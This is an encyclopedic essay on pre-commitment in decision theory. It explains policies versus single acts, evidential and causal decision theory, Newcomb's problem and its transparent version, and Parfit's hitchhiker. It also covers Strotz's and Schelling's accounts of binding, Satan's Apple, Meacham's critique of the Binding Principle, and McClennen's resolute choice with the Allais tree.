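# Pre-commitment in decision theory: choosing a policy in advance, and how little a predictor needs to know

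## Plans, acts and predictors

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choice. Most of the theory deals with single acts, where the agent compares its options using what it knows and takes the best one. An agent pre-commits when it settles in advance, by whatever means, which act it will take later. A firm that signs a contract with a penalty clause does this, and so does a government that resolves never to pay ransoms.

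Often it makes no difference whether an agent plans ahead or decides as it goes, but it matters when somebody else acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. A kidnapper who expects no ransom may take no hostages, so a government benefits from being disposed to refuse, even though paying may look better once a kidnapper holds someone. Philosophers have argued over such cases for more than fifty years, mostly using a few stylised problems in which a predictor moves before the agent does. In this literature, a predictor is anyone or anything whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's act.

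### Trees and policies

A decision tree lays out a problem in chronological order. At each branching point, either chance or the agent determines what happens next, and every path ends in a payoff. For example, a farmer will hear a weather report tomorrow morning. The report will forecast rain with probability 0.4 and dry weather with probability 0.6. After hearing it, she either harvests at once or waits a week for the crop to ripen. An immediate harvest is worth 60 whatever the report. A late harvest is worth 100 after a dry forecast and 20 after a forecast of rain.

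A policy assigns an act to each piece of information the agent might receive. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes it as a mapping from observations to actions. The farmer has two acts and two possible reports, which makes four policies.

| Policy | Expected value before the report |
|---|---|
| Harvest at once, whatever the report | 60 |
| Wait, whatever the report | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68 |
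| Harvest if rain, wait if dry | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84 |
| Wait if rain, harvest if dry | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44 |

These are ex ante values, meaning they are judged before the information arrives, while ex post values are judged afterwards. If the report is for rain, the ex post value is 60 for harvesting and 20 for waiting. If it is for dry weather, harvesting is still worth 60, but waiting is worth 100.

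The farmer could choose her policy tonight by comparing the four rows, or she could go to bed without a plan and pick the better act in the morning. She will do the same thing either way, and her prospects are worth 84 in both cases.

### Why the best plan usually consists of the best acts

The farmer's case is an instance of a general result. Write o for an observation, P(o) for its probability, π for a policy and π(o) for the act that the policy assigns to o. Let u(o, a) be the expected payoff of act a once o has arrived. The ex ante value of the policy is then

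V(π) = Σ P(o) × u(o, π(o)),

where the sum runs over all the observations the agent might make.

This formula rests on two assumptions. The probability of each observation must be the same under every policy, and the payoff of an act after one observation must not depend on what the policy prescribes after another. Weather meets the first condition because a farmer's plans do not affect whether it rains. A grain buyer could violate the second by paying more in dry years to farmers who would also deliver in wet ones.

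Where both conditions hold, each entry in the policy affects exactly one term of the sum. Replacing act a after observation o with a better act b therefore changes the policy's value by P(o) × [u(o, b) − u(o, a)], which cannot be negative. So no other policy beats one that picks the best act at each moment of choice. An observation with probability zero contributes nothing to the sum, so any act will do there. Statisticians rely on the same fact, which Evans (2026) gives as a proposition in *Theory of Statistical Inference*. A rule that minimises expected loss after each possible set of data also minimises expected loss averaged over all the data in advance.

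Trees with several choices in succession need one more step, because an early act may change what the agent observes later. The agent can handle this ordinary influence by starting with the last choices, finding the best act at each, writing in its value, and working backwards to the start. The method requires that the chance of reaching a choice, and the payoffs beyond it, do not depend on what the agent would do, either at that choice or on another branch.

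Under these conditions, commitment therefore adds nothing for an agent that maximises expected utility and keeps the same preferences throughout. The best plan and the best sequence of single acts have the same value, so if binding itself to the plan has any disadvantage, the agent gains nothing to offset it. An agent that expects its preferences to change has a separate reason to bind itself. This is why Soares and Fallenstein remark that choosing a policy is often equivalent to choosing an act in light of one's observations.

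### Two ways to compute an expected value

The formula does not specify which probabilities to use, and decision theorists disagree about which ones an agent should use when its act is correlated with a state of the world that the act does not influence.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being taken. Each possible state s gets the weight P(s | a), the probability of s given that the agent takes act a:

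EDT value of a = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s),

where U(a, s) is the utility of taking a when s obtains. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not; failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. On each line the lazy option looks better. But she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and only 20 percent confident if she does not. Studying therefore comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study.

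Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a decision asks, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. In practice this means dividing the possibilities into states that the act cannot influence, and giving each state the same weight whichever act is under review:

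CDT value of a = Σ P(s) × U(a, s).

The student should study by this rule too, because studying is what raises her chance of passing.

The two rules differ when an act is correlated with an outcome it does not influence. The same textbook uses a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which smoking is harmless and a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Suppose smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 80 percent given that she smokes and 20 percent given that she does not. Under EDT, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so she should abstain. Under CDT, the chance of cancer is a number c that her choice cannot change. Smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so she should smoke whatever c is.

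### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

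| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its forecast is right, and assume it is the same for both acts. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000. For R = 0.9, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. At R = 0.95 the figures are $950,000 and $51,000. Under CDT, R doesn't matter, because the choice can no longer affect the probability p that the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p.

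Schmidtz and Wright trace the split to how people sort the possibilities. Sorted by what the predictor forecast, as in the table above, two-boxing is better in both columns. The possibilities can also be sorted by whether the predictor was right. If it was right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000; if it was wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Neither act is now better in both columns, and the column that favours one-boxing has a probability of 90 percent. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on the contents, and one box if they could not rule out such an effect.

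Each side has an argument that the other finds hard to appreciate. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the usual two-boxer's reply to the one-boxers' argument. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody concludes that flying business class makes people rich. By this reasoning, one-boxers got more money because they were offered better boxes.

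In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before choosing, so the sum for the value of a policy has a single term, and a policy is just an act. For a follower of EDT the plan and the act agree, because one-boxing looks best both the week before and in front of the boxes. A follower of CDT can cause the million to be there by adopting a firm plan to one-box before the predictor has gathered its information, but no choice can cause this afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent would pay beforehand for the chance to commit itself to an act that it would later reject.

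### The transparent version

In Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, observes that followers of CDT and EDT both tend to end up poor in this version, because both theories recommend taking both boxes. Once the agent sees the million, its probability is 1 whichever act the agent chooses, so one-boxing is no longer even good news. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, while taking one pays $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Schmidtz and Wright would take one box if they knew only what one-boxers and two-boxers earn on average, but they too would take both if they could see inside.

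The set-up must also specify which part of the agent's policy the predictor responds to. Suppose the predictor is perfect and fills the box only for agents who would take one box if they saw it full. The agent may now see either a full box or an empty one, so there are again four policies.

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
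| Take one | Take both | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Leaves it empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |

An agent that chooses act by act, taking whatever looks best at each decision point given what it knows then, ends up in the bottom row with $1,000. An agent that compares whole policies gets $1,000,000. The best plan therefore yields $999,000 more than the best individual acts, whereas for the farmer the two yielded the same amount.

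The step that fails is the replacement of one entry by a better one. Consider the policy of taking one box on seeing it full and both on seeing it empty, and change the first entry to "take both". Within the branch where the box is full, this improves the payoff by $1,000. But the change also moves the probability of that branch from 1 to 0. The probability of an observation now depends on the policy, so the formula has to read

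V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o, π(o)),

with P(o | π) for the probability of o when the agent's policy is π. An agent that considers only the payoffs u, after the observation has come in, leaves out the larger part of what the entry did.

The $1,001,000 payoff appears nowhere in the table because, with a perfect predictor, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees a full one. An agent tempted by that payoff is therefore tempted by something that never happens. A small error rate makes the payoff possible without changing the ranking of the policies. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an agent who always takes both boxes finds a full box once in a hundred trials, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

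Predictors can also make it profitable to randomise. In the farmer's problem, a coin toss between two acts can never be worth more than the better of the two, because the value of a mixture is the average of its parts. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) contains a problem where this is false. The agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or pay nothing and take neither. A predictor has put $3 in a box that it did not expect the agent to take, and its chance of foreseeing any option is the fourth power of the probability with which the agent takes that option. Always taking the same box loses a dollar, because the predictor foresees it. Never taking a box earns nothing. The best policy is to take a box about 4.6 percent of the time, which is worth about one cent because the predictor still mostly expects the agent to take neither. The gain is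 small, but no single act in the problem has a positive value when the agent takes it with certainty.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same problem can arise without boxes or demons. In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises a great reward for a lift home, which he can pay only when he gets there. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he lies so badly that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he would not pay once he was home, because paying would then be worse for him than not paying. The driver can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

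Parfit thinks that a man who knows he is like this cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though the decision would get him home: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To get home, the man would have to be a different sort of person and know that he was.

Later versions of Parfit's case raise the stake from a cold night to death. In the version that Academian and Heighn reproduce in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is running out of water and the driver is an expert reader of faces. Parfit gives no sums, but suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000, the payment is $1,000, and the driver reads faces perfectly. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets $999,000, and one whose policy is to refuse gets nothing. Once in town, however, the traveller gets $1,000,000 by refusing and $999,000 by paying. Adding $1,000 to each outcome gives the payoffs of the transparent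 Newcomb problem. An agent who forgoes the extra $1,000 gets $1,000,000, one who would not forgo it gets $1,000, and one who is trusted and then defects gets $1,001,000. The one structural difference is that a traveller left in the desert has no further choice to make, whereas an agent with an empty box does.

### Which standpoint, and how much foresight

Everyone agrees on these sums, but not on what they imply about rationality. Greene locates the disagreement by treating Newcomb's problem as an experiment. If the experimenter holds the contents of the boxes fixed and varies the act, subjects who take both boxes come out $1,000 ahead. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory that subjects follow, and lets the predictor examine each subject, those whose theory recommends one box tend to get $1,000,000 and the rest tend to get $1,000. Both findings are correct, but the experiments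 have different independent variables, and the disagreement is over which one a theory of rational choice should be about.

There are three main answers. Some theorists keep act-by-act choice as the standard and treat binding as an additional tool, where binding is an earlier act that settles the later choice by removing or penalising alternatives. Others defend resolute choice, in which a rational agent carries out the plan it has adopted, without external binding, even where a fresh choice would favour another act. The third answer is updateless choice, in which the agent follows the policy that was best before the information arrived, even after it has arrived.

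The other large question concerns the predictor, and it can be studied without first settling what is rational. Parfit's stranger relies on a blush. The predictor in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* scanned the agent's brain the night before, while Schmidtz and Wright specify only a record of being right nine times in ten, and Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has a copy of an artificial agent's source code. These predictors differ in how early they get their information, how accurate and detailed it is, and whether they could see a commitment by the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the two extremes. A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing at exactly the rate at which the agent one-boxes. A random predictor's forecasts are unrelated to the agent's policy, so the farmer's arithmetic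 applies again and commitment doesn't help the agent. The stakes, as well as the predictor, determine how far from guesswork the forecasts must be before commitment helps.

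## The view that rational choice goes act by act and binding is an extra tool

Supporters of act-by-act choice judge an act by what it can still affect. Nothing the agent does now can change the past or a prediction that has already been made, so neither is a reason to choose the worse of two options. Binding oneself in advance is also an act, so the same rule applies to it. An agent who gets the chance early enough should work out what the effects of binding itself are worth and pay up to that amount.

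### Strotz and Schelling

Economists developed the theory of binding in the mid-1950s, starting from two different problems. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz considered a consumer who gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. The weight changes as the date approaches, so a plan that looked best last month may not look best now, even though everything has gone as expected. Strotz showed that the consumer can count on keeping to the original plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each extra day of delay, so that a pleasure t days away has weight k^t for some constant k.

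Suppose a woman gives full weight to today's pleasures and half weight to all later ones. She has money she can spend on Sunday, Monday or Tuesday, and spending it would be worth 60, 100 or 150 to her on the day. On Sunday she values the three options at 60, 50 and 75, so she plans to wait until Tuesday. But on Monday, spending at once is worth 100 to her and waiting is worth 75, so she spends the money that day, the option she valued least on Sunday.

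Strotz describes two things that a person with foresight can do. She can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for her later self; the woman might lock the money away until Tuesday. Or she can resign herself to the conflict and choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz calls this consistent planning, and later writers call it sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser works out what she will do later, takes that as given, and picks her present act accordingly. The woman foresees that she will spend any leftover money on Monday, so her real options are to spend it on Sunday, which is worth 60, or on Monday, which is worth 50. She spends it on Sunday. A lock is worth up to 15 to her because it would let her get 75 instead of 60.

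In either case, she doesn't stick to Sunday's plan on Monday merely because she made it. Strotz thinks it is irrational to obey a plan that was once optimal and no longer is, but he sees nothing irrational in paying for binding. He took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thinks the reason people don't bind themselves more often is that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will turn up, so they also pay to keep their options open.

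Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treated binding as a way to influence an opponent. A general who burns the bridge behind his army cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire has to take that into account. The agent's preferences need not change in such cases. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $300 for a painting, and the dealer would take anything over $200. Before they meet, the buyer signs a bond under which he forfeits $150 if he pays more than $210. He would now rather walk away than pay $250, and a dealer who has seen the bond can sell at $210 or not at all. The buyer never pays the forfeit. He gains because the bond changed what the dealer expected him to do. The predictor in a Newcomb problem is in much the same position as the dealer.

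If Parfit's hitchhiker is a sophisticated chooser, he knows he would not follow a plan to pay once he got home. But suppose he could sign a note in the desert that would cost him more than the reward if he defaulted. He would then pay at home because paying would be the better act, and the driver would take him. On the act-by-act view, a hitchhiker who can't sign such a note reasons just as well but lacks a way to bind himself.

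### Satan's Apple

In these examples, act-by-act choice goes badly only when the agent's preferences have changed or somebody else is responding to its dispositions. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) constructed a case with neither feature in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden.

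In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the first piece a value of 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and gives expulsion a value of −10. For any single piece, if she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one. If she is going to take only finitely many others, she can take this one too without being expelled. Either way, taking it leaves her better off by the value of the piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all. The whole apple is worth 1, so after the penalty she ends up with −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and taking only the first ten would have given her 1023/1024.

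Eve cannot use the usual method for a sequence of decisions, working backwards from the last choice, because there is no last choice. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what she should do depends on how her present choice bears on her later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. If she can bind herself at the start, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no others. No such plan is best, since a million and one pieces would be better still, but any large number will do.

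In the remaining case, Eve cannot bind herself and is certain that none of her choices affects a later one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality then requires her to take every piece. A provisional plan to stop after a million would not help, because when the next piece arrives, taking it still has a higher value than refusing it.

Arntzenius and colleagues try to make the conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers, each in a separate cubicle and in charge of one piece. All of them want only what is best for her. Adviser 37 knows that he cannot influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37, and every other adviser should do the same with his own piece. Together they get her expelled, yet it is hard to identify one who gave bad advice. A follower of EDT could say that adviser 37 has a reason to refuse, because if the advisers are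 alike, his refusal is evidence that the others refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea that Eve's choices are irrational as a pattern even if each of them is rational. They argue that such a norm could not move anyone to act, since people face particular decisions at particular times. They write that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind," but they do fault an agent who neglects an earlier act that would have helped. Their example is Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the prize, so he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" throughout. If Fred could have formed an intention at the start that made "1" more likely, he was irrational not to, but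 otherwise he made no mistake.

Binding helps Eve only if it is very reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out to the three philosophers that small independent risks add up over an infinite sequence. If Eve, once committed, still has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, then with probability 1 she takes infinitely many pieces.

*Satan's Apple* also bears on the "money pump" argument against certain preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. Philosophers treat this as a sign that her preferences are defective. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, which examines binding among other proposed solutions, finds that agents like Eve can also be money-pumped, though their preferences have no obvious defect. So anyone who thinks Eve is rational has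 to be careful about inferring irrationality from predictable loss in other cases.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this defence into a claim he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not state the principle explicitly, but they confirmed to Meacham that it is their position.

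Meacham distinguishes two accounts of what the principle could mean by an agent's ability to bind itself. The agent might have extra options, which are single acts that settle its later conduct, or it might have extra willpower, so that it always carries out its plans. He argues that the principle makes sense only if binding means extra options, because willpower does nothing for an agent who always follows standard decision theory. Such an agent would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory even without willpower, and it could not carry out a plan that conflicts with the theory without departing from the theory.

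He then defines binding as extra options. A decision problem consists of the agent's present degrees of belief, its utilities and the acts open to it. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every possible decision problem, so it is a policy with a wider range of inputs. A decision tree becomes a binding tree when each choice point gains one new act for every comprehensive strategy. The new act leads straight to the outcome the agent would reach by following that strategy from there on. An agent who can bind itself is an agent in a binding tree. When Satan offers the first piece, Eve can take it, refuse it, or choose an act that leaves her with exactly a million pieces and her place in the Garden.

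### Meacham's argument from mixed acts

Meacham rejects the principle because it resembles a defence of CDT that few people accept. The defence concerns Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city weeks ago, using a very reliable forecast of where the man would be. If the man follows CDT, he cannot settle on a destination, because as soon as he expects to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer, and vice versa. In a version Meacham takes from Reed Richter, the man stands halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, five hours before jackals come out to eat him. He turns back each time he gets nearer to one city, and wastes four hours in the desert before he heads for the closer one.

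Some defenders of CDT reply that the problem disappears if the man can perform a mixed act, letting a chance device choose between his options. The corresponding principle is that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot perform mixed acts. Meacham finds this principle implausible. A man who can toss a coin that Death cannot foresee has an even chance of survival, but the man in the original story has almost none, so they face different problems. Access to a coin is desirable, but so is omniscience, and nobody thinks we may ignore what a theory recommends to agents who are not omniscient.

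He makes the same complaint about binding. Adding binding acts to a decision tree creates a different decision problem, so the fact that Eve would have been all right if she could have bound herself doesn't make the theory's advice in her actual situation any better.

Meacham does accept a related claim, that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then failing to avoid it does not count against any particular rule. But this claim does not protect standard decision theory, because some rules do avoid the result without binding. One of them is his own "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to perform whatever act it would have bound itself to at the outset.

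Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the parallel with mixed acts but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and he is sympathetic to the idea that they also need to be able to bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, by contrast, say that being unable to bind oneself is no deficiency in rationality. If the idea Schwarz favours is right, an Eve who cannot bind herself falls short of ideal rationality, so her losses tell us less about how ideal agents should choose.

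The parallel is weaker than Meacham suggests, though the difference does not help the principle. In the Damascus story, the coin creates an even chance of living, which neither city offered. Binding creates no new outcome for Eve, because Meacham defines a binding act as one that only produces what some series of ordinary acts would have produced. Eve could have had her million pieces by taking a million and then refusing the rest, so it is harder to blame the situation for her loss.

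Supporters of act-by-act choice can give up the Binding Principle and keep their view. They can ask which piece Eve should have refused. Since she takes infinitely many others, refusing piece 37 would have lost her that piece and gained her nothing, and the same is true of every other piece she takes. Meacham answers that she should have followed a different rule. Whether that is a good answer depends on whether a theory of rationality is supposed to evaluate rules or acts, which is also what Greene thought the dispute over Newcomb's problem was about. Meacham's argument succeeds against the principle, because what an agent could do with more options doesn't settle what is reasonable with fewer. It doesn't refute act-by-act choice, and he doesn't claim it does. He counts Eve's loss against it, but allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the best theory overall.

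### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Newcomb's problem has only one choice, rather than the infinitely many in Eve's problem, but there too followers of CDT expect to end up much poorer than people who take one box. Critics therefore ask them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper reply that the predictor is good at forecasting irrational behaviour and pays handsomely for it, so irrational people will get rich, but getting rich does not make them rational.

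Meacham finds the reply unsatisfying. The reply shows that CDT is consistent, since someone who believes that taking both boxes is rational can explain other people's wealth and keep that belief. But it gives a follower of EDT no reason to adopt CDT. On EDT, an act is rational precisely because a predictor reliably rewards it in advance, so the predictor was not rewarding irrationality.

He thinks more highly of replies that raise the same problem for EDT. One example is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where followers of EDT take both boxes and mostly end up with $1,000. Meacham takes another from a 2008 paper by Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether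 the bet will win. A follower of CDT ignores this, because it reveals nothing that she can influence, and backs the Yankees every time. She can expect nine wins and one loss, a profit of $7. A follower of EDT backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose $7.

As Meacham points out, the Binding Principle, which three causal decision theorists devised as a defence, would strengthen the best-known argument against their theory. A follower of EDT who can bind herself will commit to the Yankees before the predictor speaks, and to one box before she sees what the transparent boxes hold. She loses only when she cannot bind herself, so under the principle her losses do not count against EDT. The principle does not protect CDT in the same way in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor might have made the forecast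 before the agent was born, in which case no binding act of hers could influence it. Without the principle, each theory loses money in some cases, and the question no longer favours either.

The question also assumes that a disposition to take one box makes people richer in general. Schwarz disputes this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so those who would take one box in the original get $1,000 and those who would take both get $1,001,000. With perfect demons, being a one-boxer is worth $999,000 more in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 less in the Revenge. An agent choosing its disposition in advance should therefore become a one-boxer only if it thinks the original problem is at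 least slightly more likely than the Revenge.

A reader of Schwarz objected that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, since people constantly judge someone's character before deciding whether to trust them, and hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness. Schwarz replied that this may be true if people care only about things like money, but that real people also care about integrity and doing the right thing. The reader makes a strong point about which dispositions are useful. But the point concerns which predictors people are likely to meet, and a supporter of act-by-act choice can agree that in such a world people benefit from becoming trustworthy before others judge them.

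### A contract in Newcomb's problem

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, calculated how much binding is worth under each theory. Before the usual choice between one box and two, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the agent signs, the predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the opaque box. If the agent does not sign, the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

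| Policy | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent signs the contract and then takes one box. Once the contract is in force, taking the second box brings in $1,000 but costs $2,000, so CDT recommends leaving it. An EDT agent refuses to sign because it will take one box anyway. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of EDT for sequences of choices, one in which the agent treats only its next act as evidence and one in which it treats its whole future policy as evidence. Both versions refuse to sign, and they assign the same values to the options.

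The contract binds the agent through a penalty, so the agent still makes a decision when it reaches the boxes. Schwarz considers a more drastic kind of binding, which turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Such an agent ends up taking one box, but on his account it never decides to. He can therefore hold that nobody rationally decides to take one box, while agreeing that a rational agent may end up taking it.

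Followers of EDT can do without the contract only if they don't see into the boxes before choosing. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent who may look into the opaque box first. Followers of EDT decline, because they know they would take both boxes after looking. For the version that treats only the next act as evidence, looking is worth at most $501,000 and not looking is worth $990,000. Declining to look therefore serves the same purpose as the contract, and it is free. If the boxes are transparent and they cannot avoid looking, they can expect only $11,000 without the contract, so they too should be willing to pay $300,000 for it.

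How much a follower of CDT should pay for the contract depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to the box being full if it does not sign. Without the contract it will take both boxes, which is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, while signing at price c is worth $1,000,000 − c. It should therefore sign if c is below $999,000 − p × $1,000,000. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it will take both boxes if it does not sign, and it knows that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, so it should put p at 0.01 and be willing to pay up to $989,000. At even odds, which would be a strange assumption for such a chooser, the limit would be $499,000. If the contract is offered only after the predictor has made the forecast, the chooser should pay nothing.

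## The view that a rational agent carries out its own plan

An agent who chooses act by act and would gain from a commitment needs a device to enforce it, such as signing a contract or locking something away, and this usually takes resources. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* that a rational agent can often do without such a device. He defended resolute choice, the view that an adopted plan itself gives the agent a reason to carry it out when the time comes. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen describes this as a capacity to coordinate with one's own future selves. He points out that all enforcement uses up scarce resources, so agents who can coordinate only through enforcement end up with a second-best outcome.

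McClennen rejects separability, the principle that an agent should evaluate each later choice as if the decision tree began there. Under this principle, the agent's earlier plans and what might have happened on other branches matter only if they affect the remaining options. Working backwards from the last choice relies on separability. McClennen instead holds that the right option at one point may depend on earlier and later choices in the plan. A 1992 review of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* in *Mind* remarks that this change, which may look minor, conflicts with conditions decision theorists standardly impose.

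### The Allais tree

An agent that maximises expected utility and keeps the same preferences usually does not need resolve if nobody is predicting its actions, but an agent that ranks risks in some other way may. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known preferences of this second kind in 1953.

Suppose a woman holds a ticket with an 89 percent chance of paying nothing and an 11 percent chance of letting her choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she plans to take the sure million, the ticket gives her an 11 percent chance of $1 million, while planning to gamble gives her a 10 percent chance (0.11 × 10/11) of $5 million. Like many people, she prefers the second prospect, because she will probably get nothing either way and a prize five times as large seems worth losing one percentage point. But if she does get to choose, the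 million is certain and the gamble has a 1 in 11 chance of leaving her with nothing, so she now prefers the million.

No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, her preference for the sure million at the desk means that u($1m) > (10/11) × u($5m). Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m), so she should have planned to take the million. Her preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which the ranking of two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. Her ranking does depend on what the third outcome is. If the 89 percent branch paid $1 million instead of nothing, planning to take the million at the desk would guarantee her $1 million, and she might well plan that.

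The economist Lotito compares myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without checking whether she will follow it. The table covers two cases for the sophisticated chooser, one in which she has no way to bind herself and one in which she can pay a lawyer $10,000 at the outset to gamble on her behalf.

| Chooser | Plan at the outset | What happens at the desk | Prospect at the outset |
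|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Gamble | She takes the million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated, no lawyer | Take the million, because she foresees that she will | She takes the million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated, with lawyer | Gamble | The lawyer gambles | 10% chance of $5 million, less $10,000 in every case |
| Resolute | Gamble | She gambles | 10% chance of $5 million |

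The resolute chooser gets the prospect that all of them preferred at the start, and she is $10,000 better off than the lawyer's client however the lottery turns out. Orthodox theorists conclude from such trees that the woman's preferences are defective. Etchart (2002) replies that the usual arguments that violating independence leads to dynamic inconsistency depend on specific, mostly implicit assumptions, which one may reasonably drop. An agent who drops separability can have Allais preferences and still carry out her plans.

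It is harder to explain why the woman at the desk should care about this. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen wants a plan that the agent can defend both when she makes it and when she acts on it, and he argues that resolve saves resources she values at both times. This works if she would otherwise have hired the lawyer, because at the desk she prefers the gamble and the $10,000 to the gamble alone. But if no lawyer was available, she would otherwise have arrived free to take the million, which she now prefers to gambling. Resolve then saves her nothing, and the argument depends entirely on her rejecting separability.

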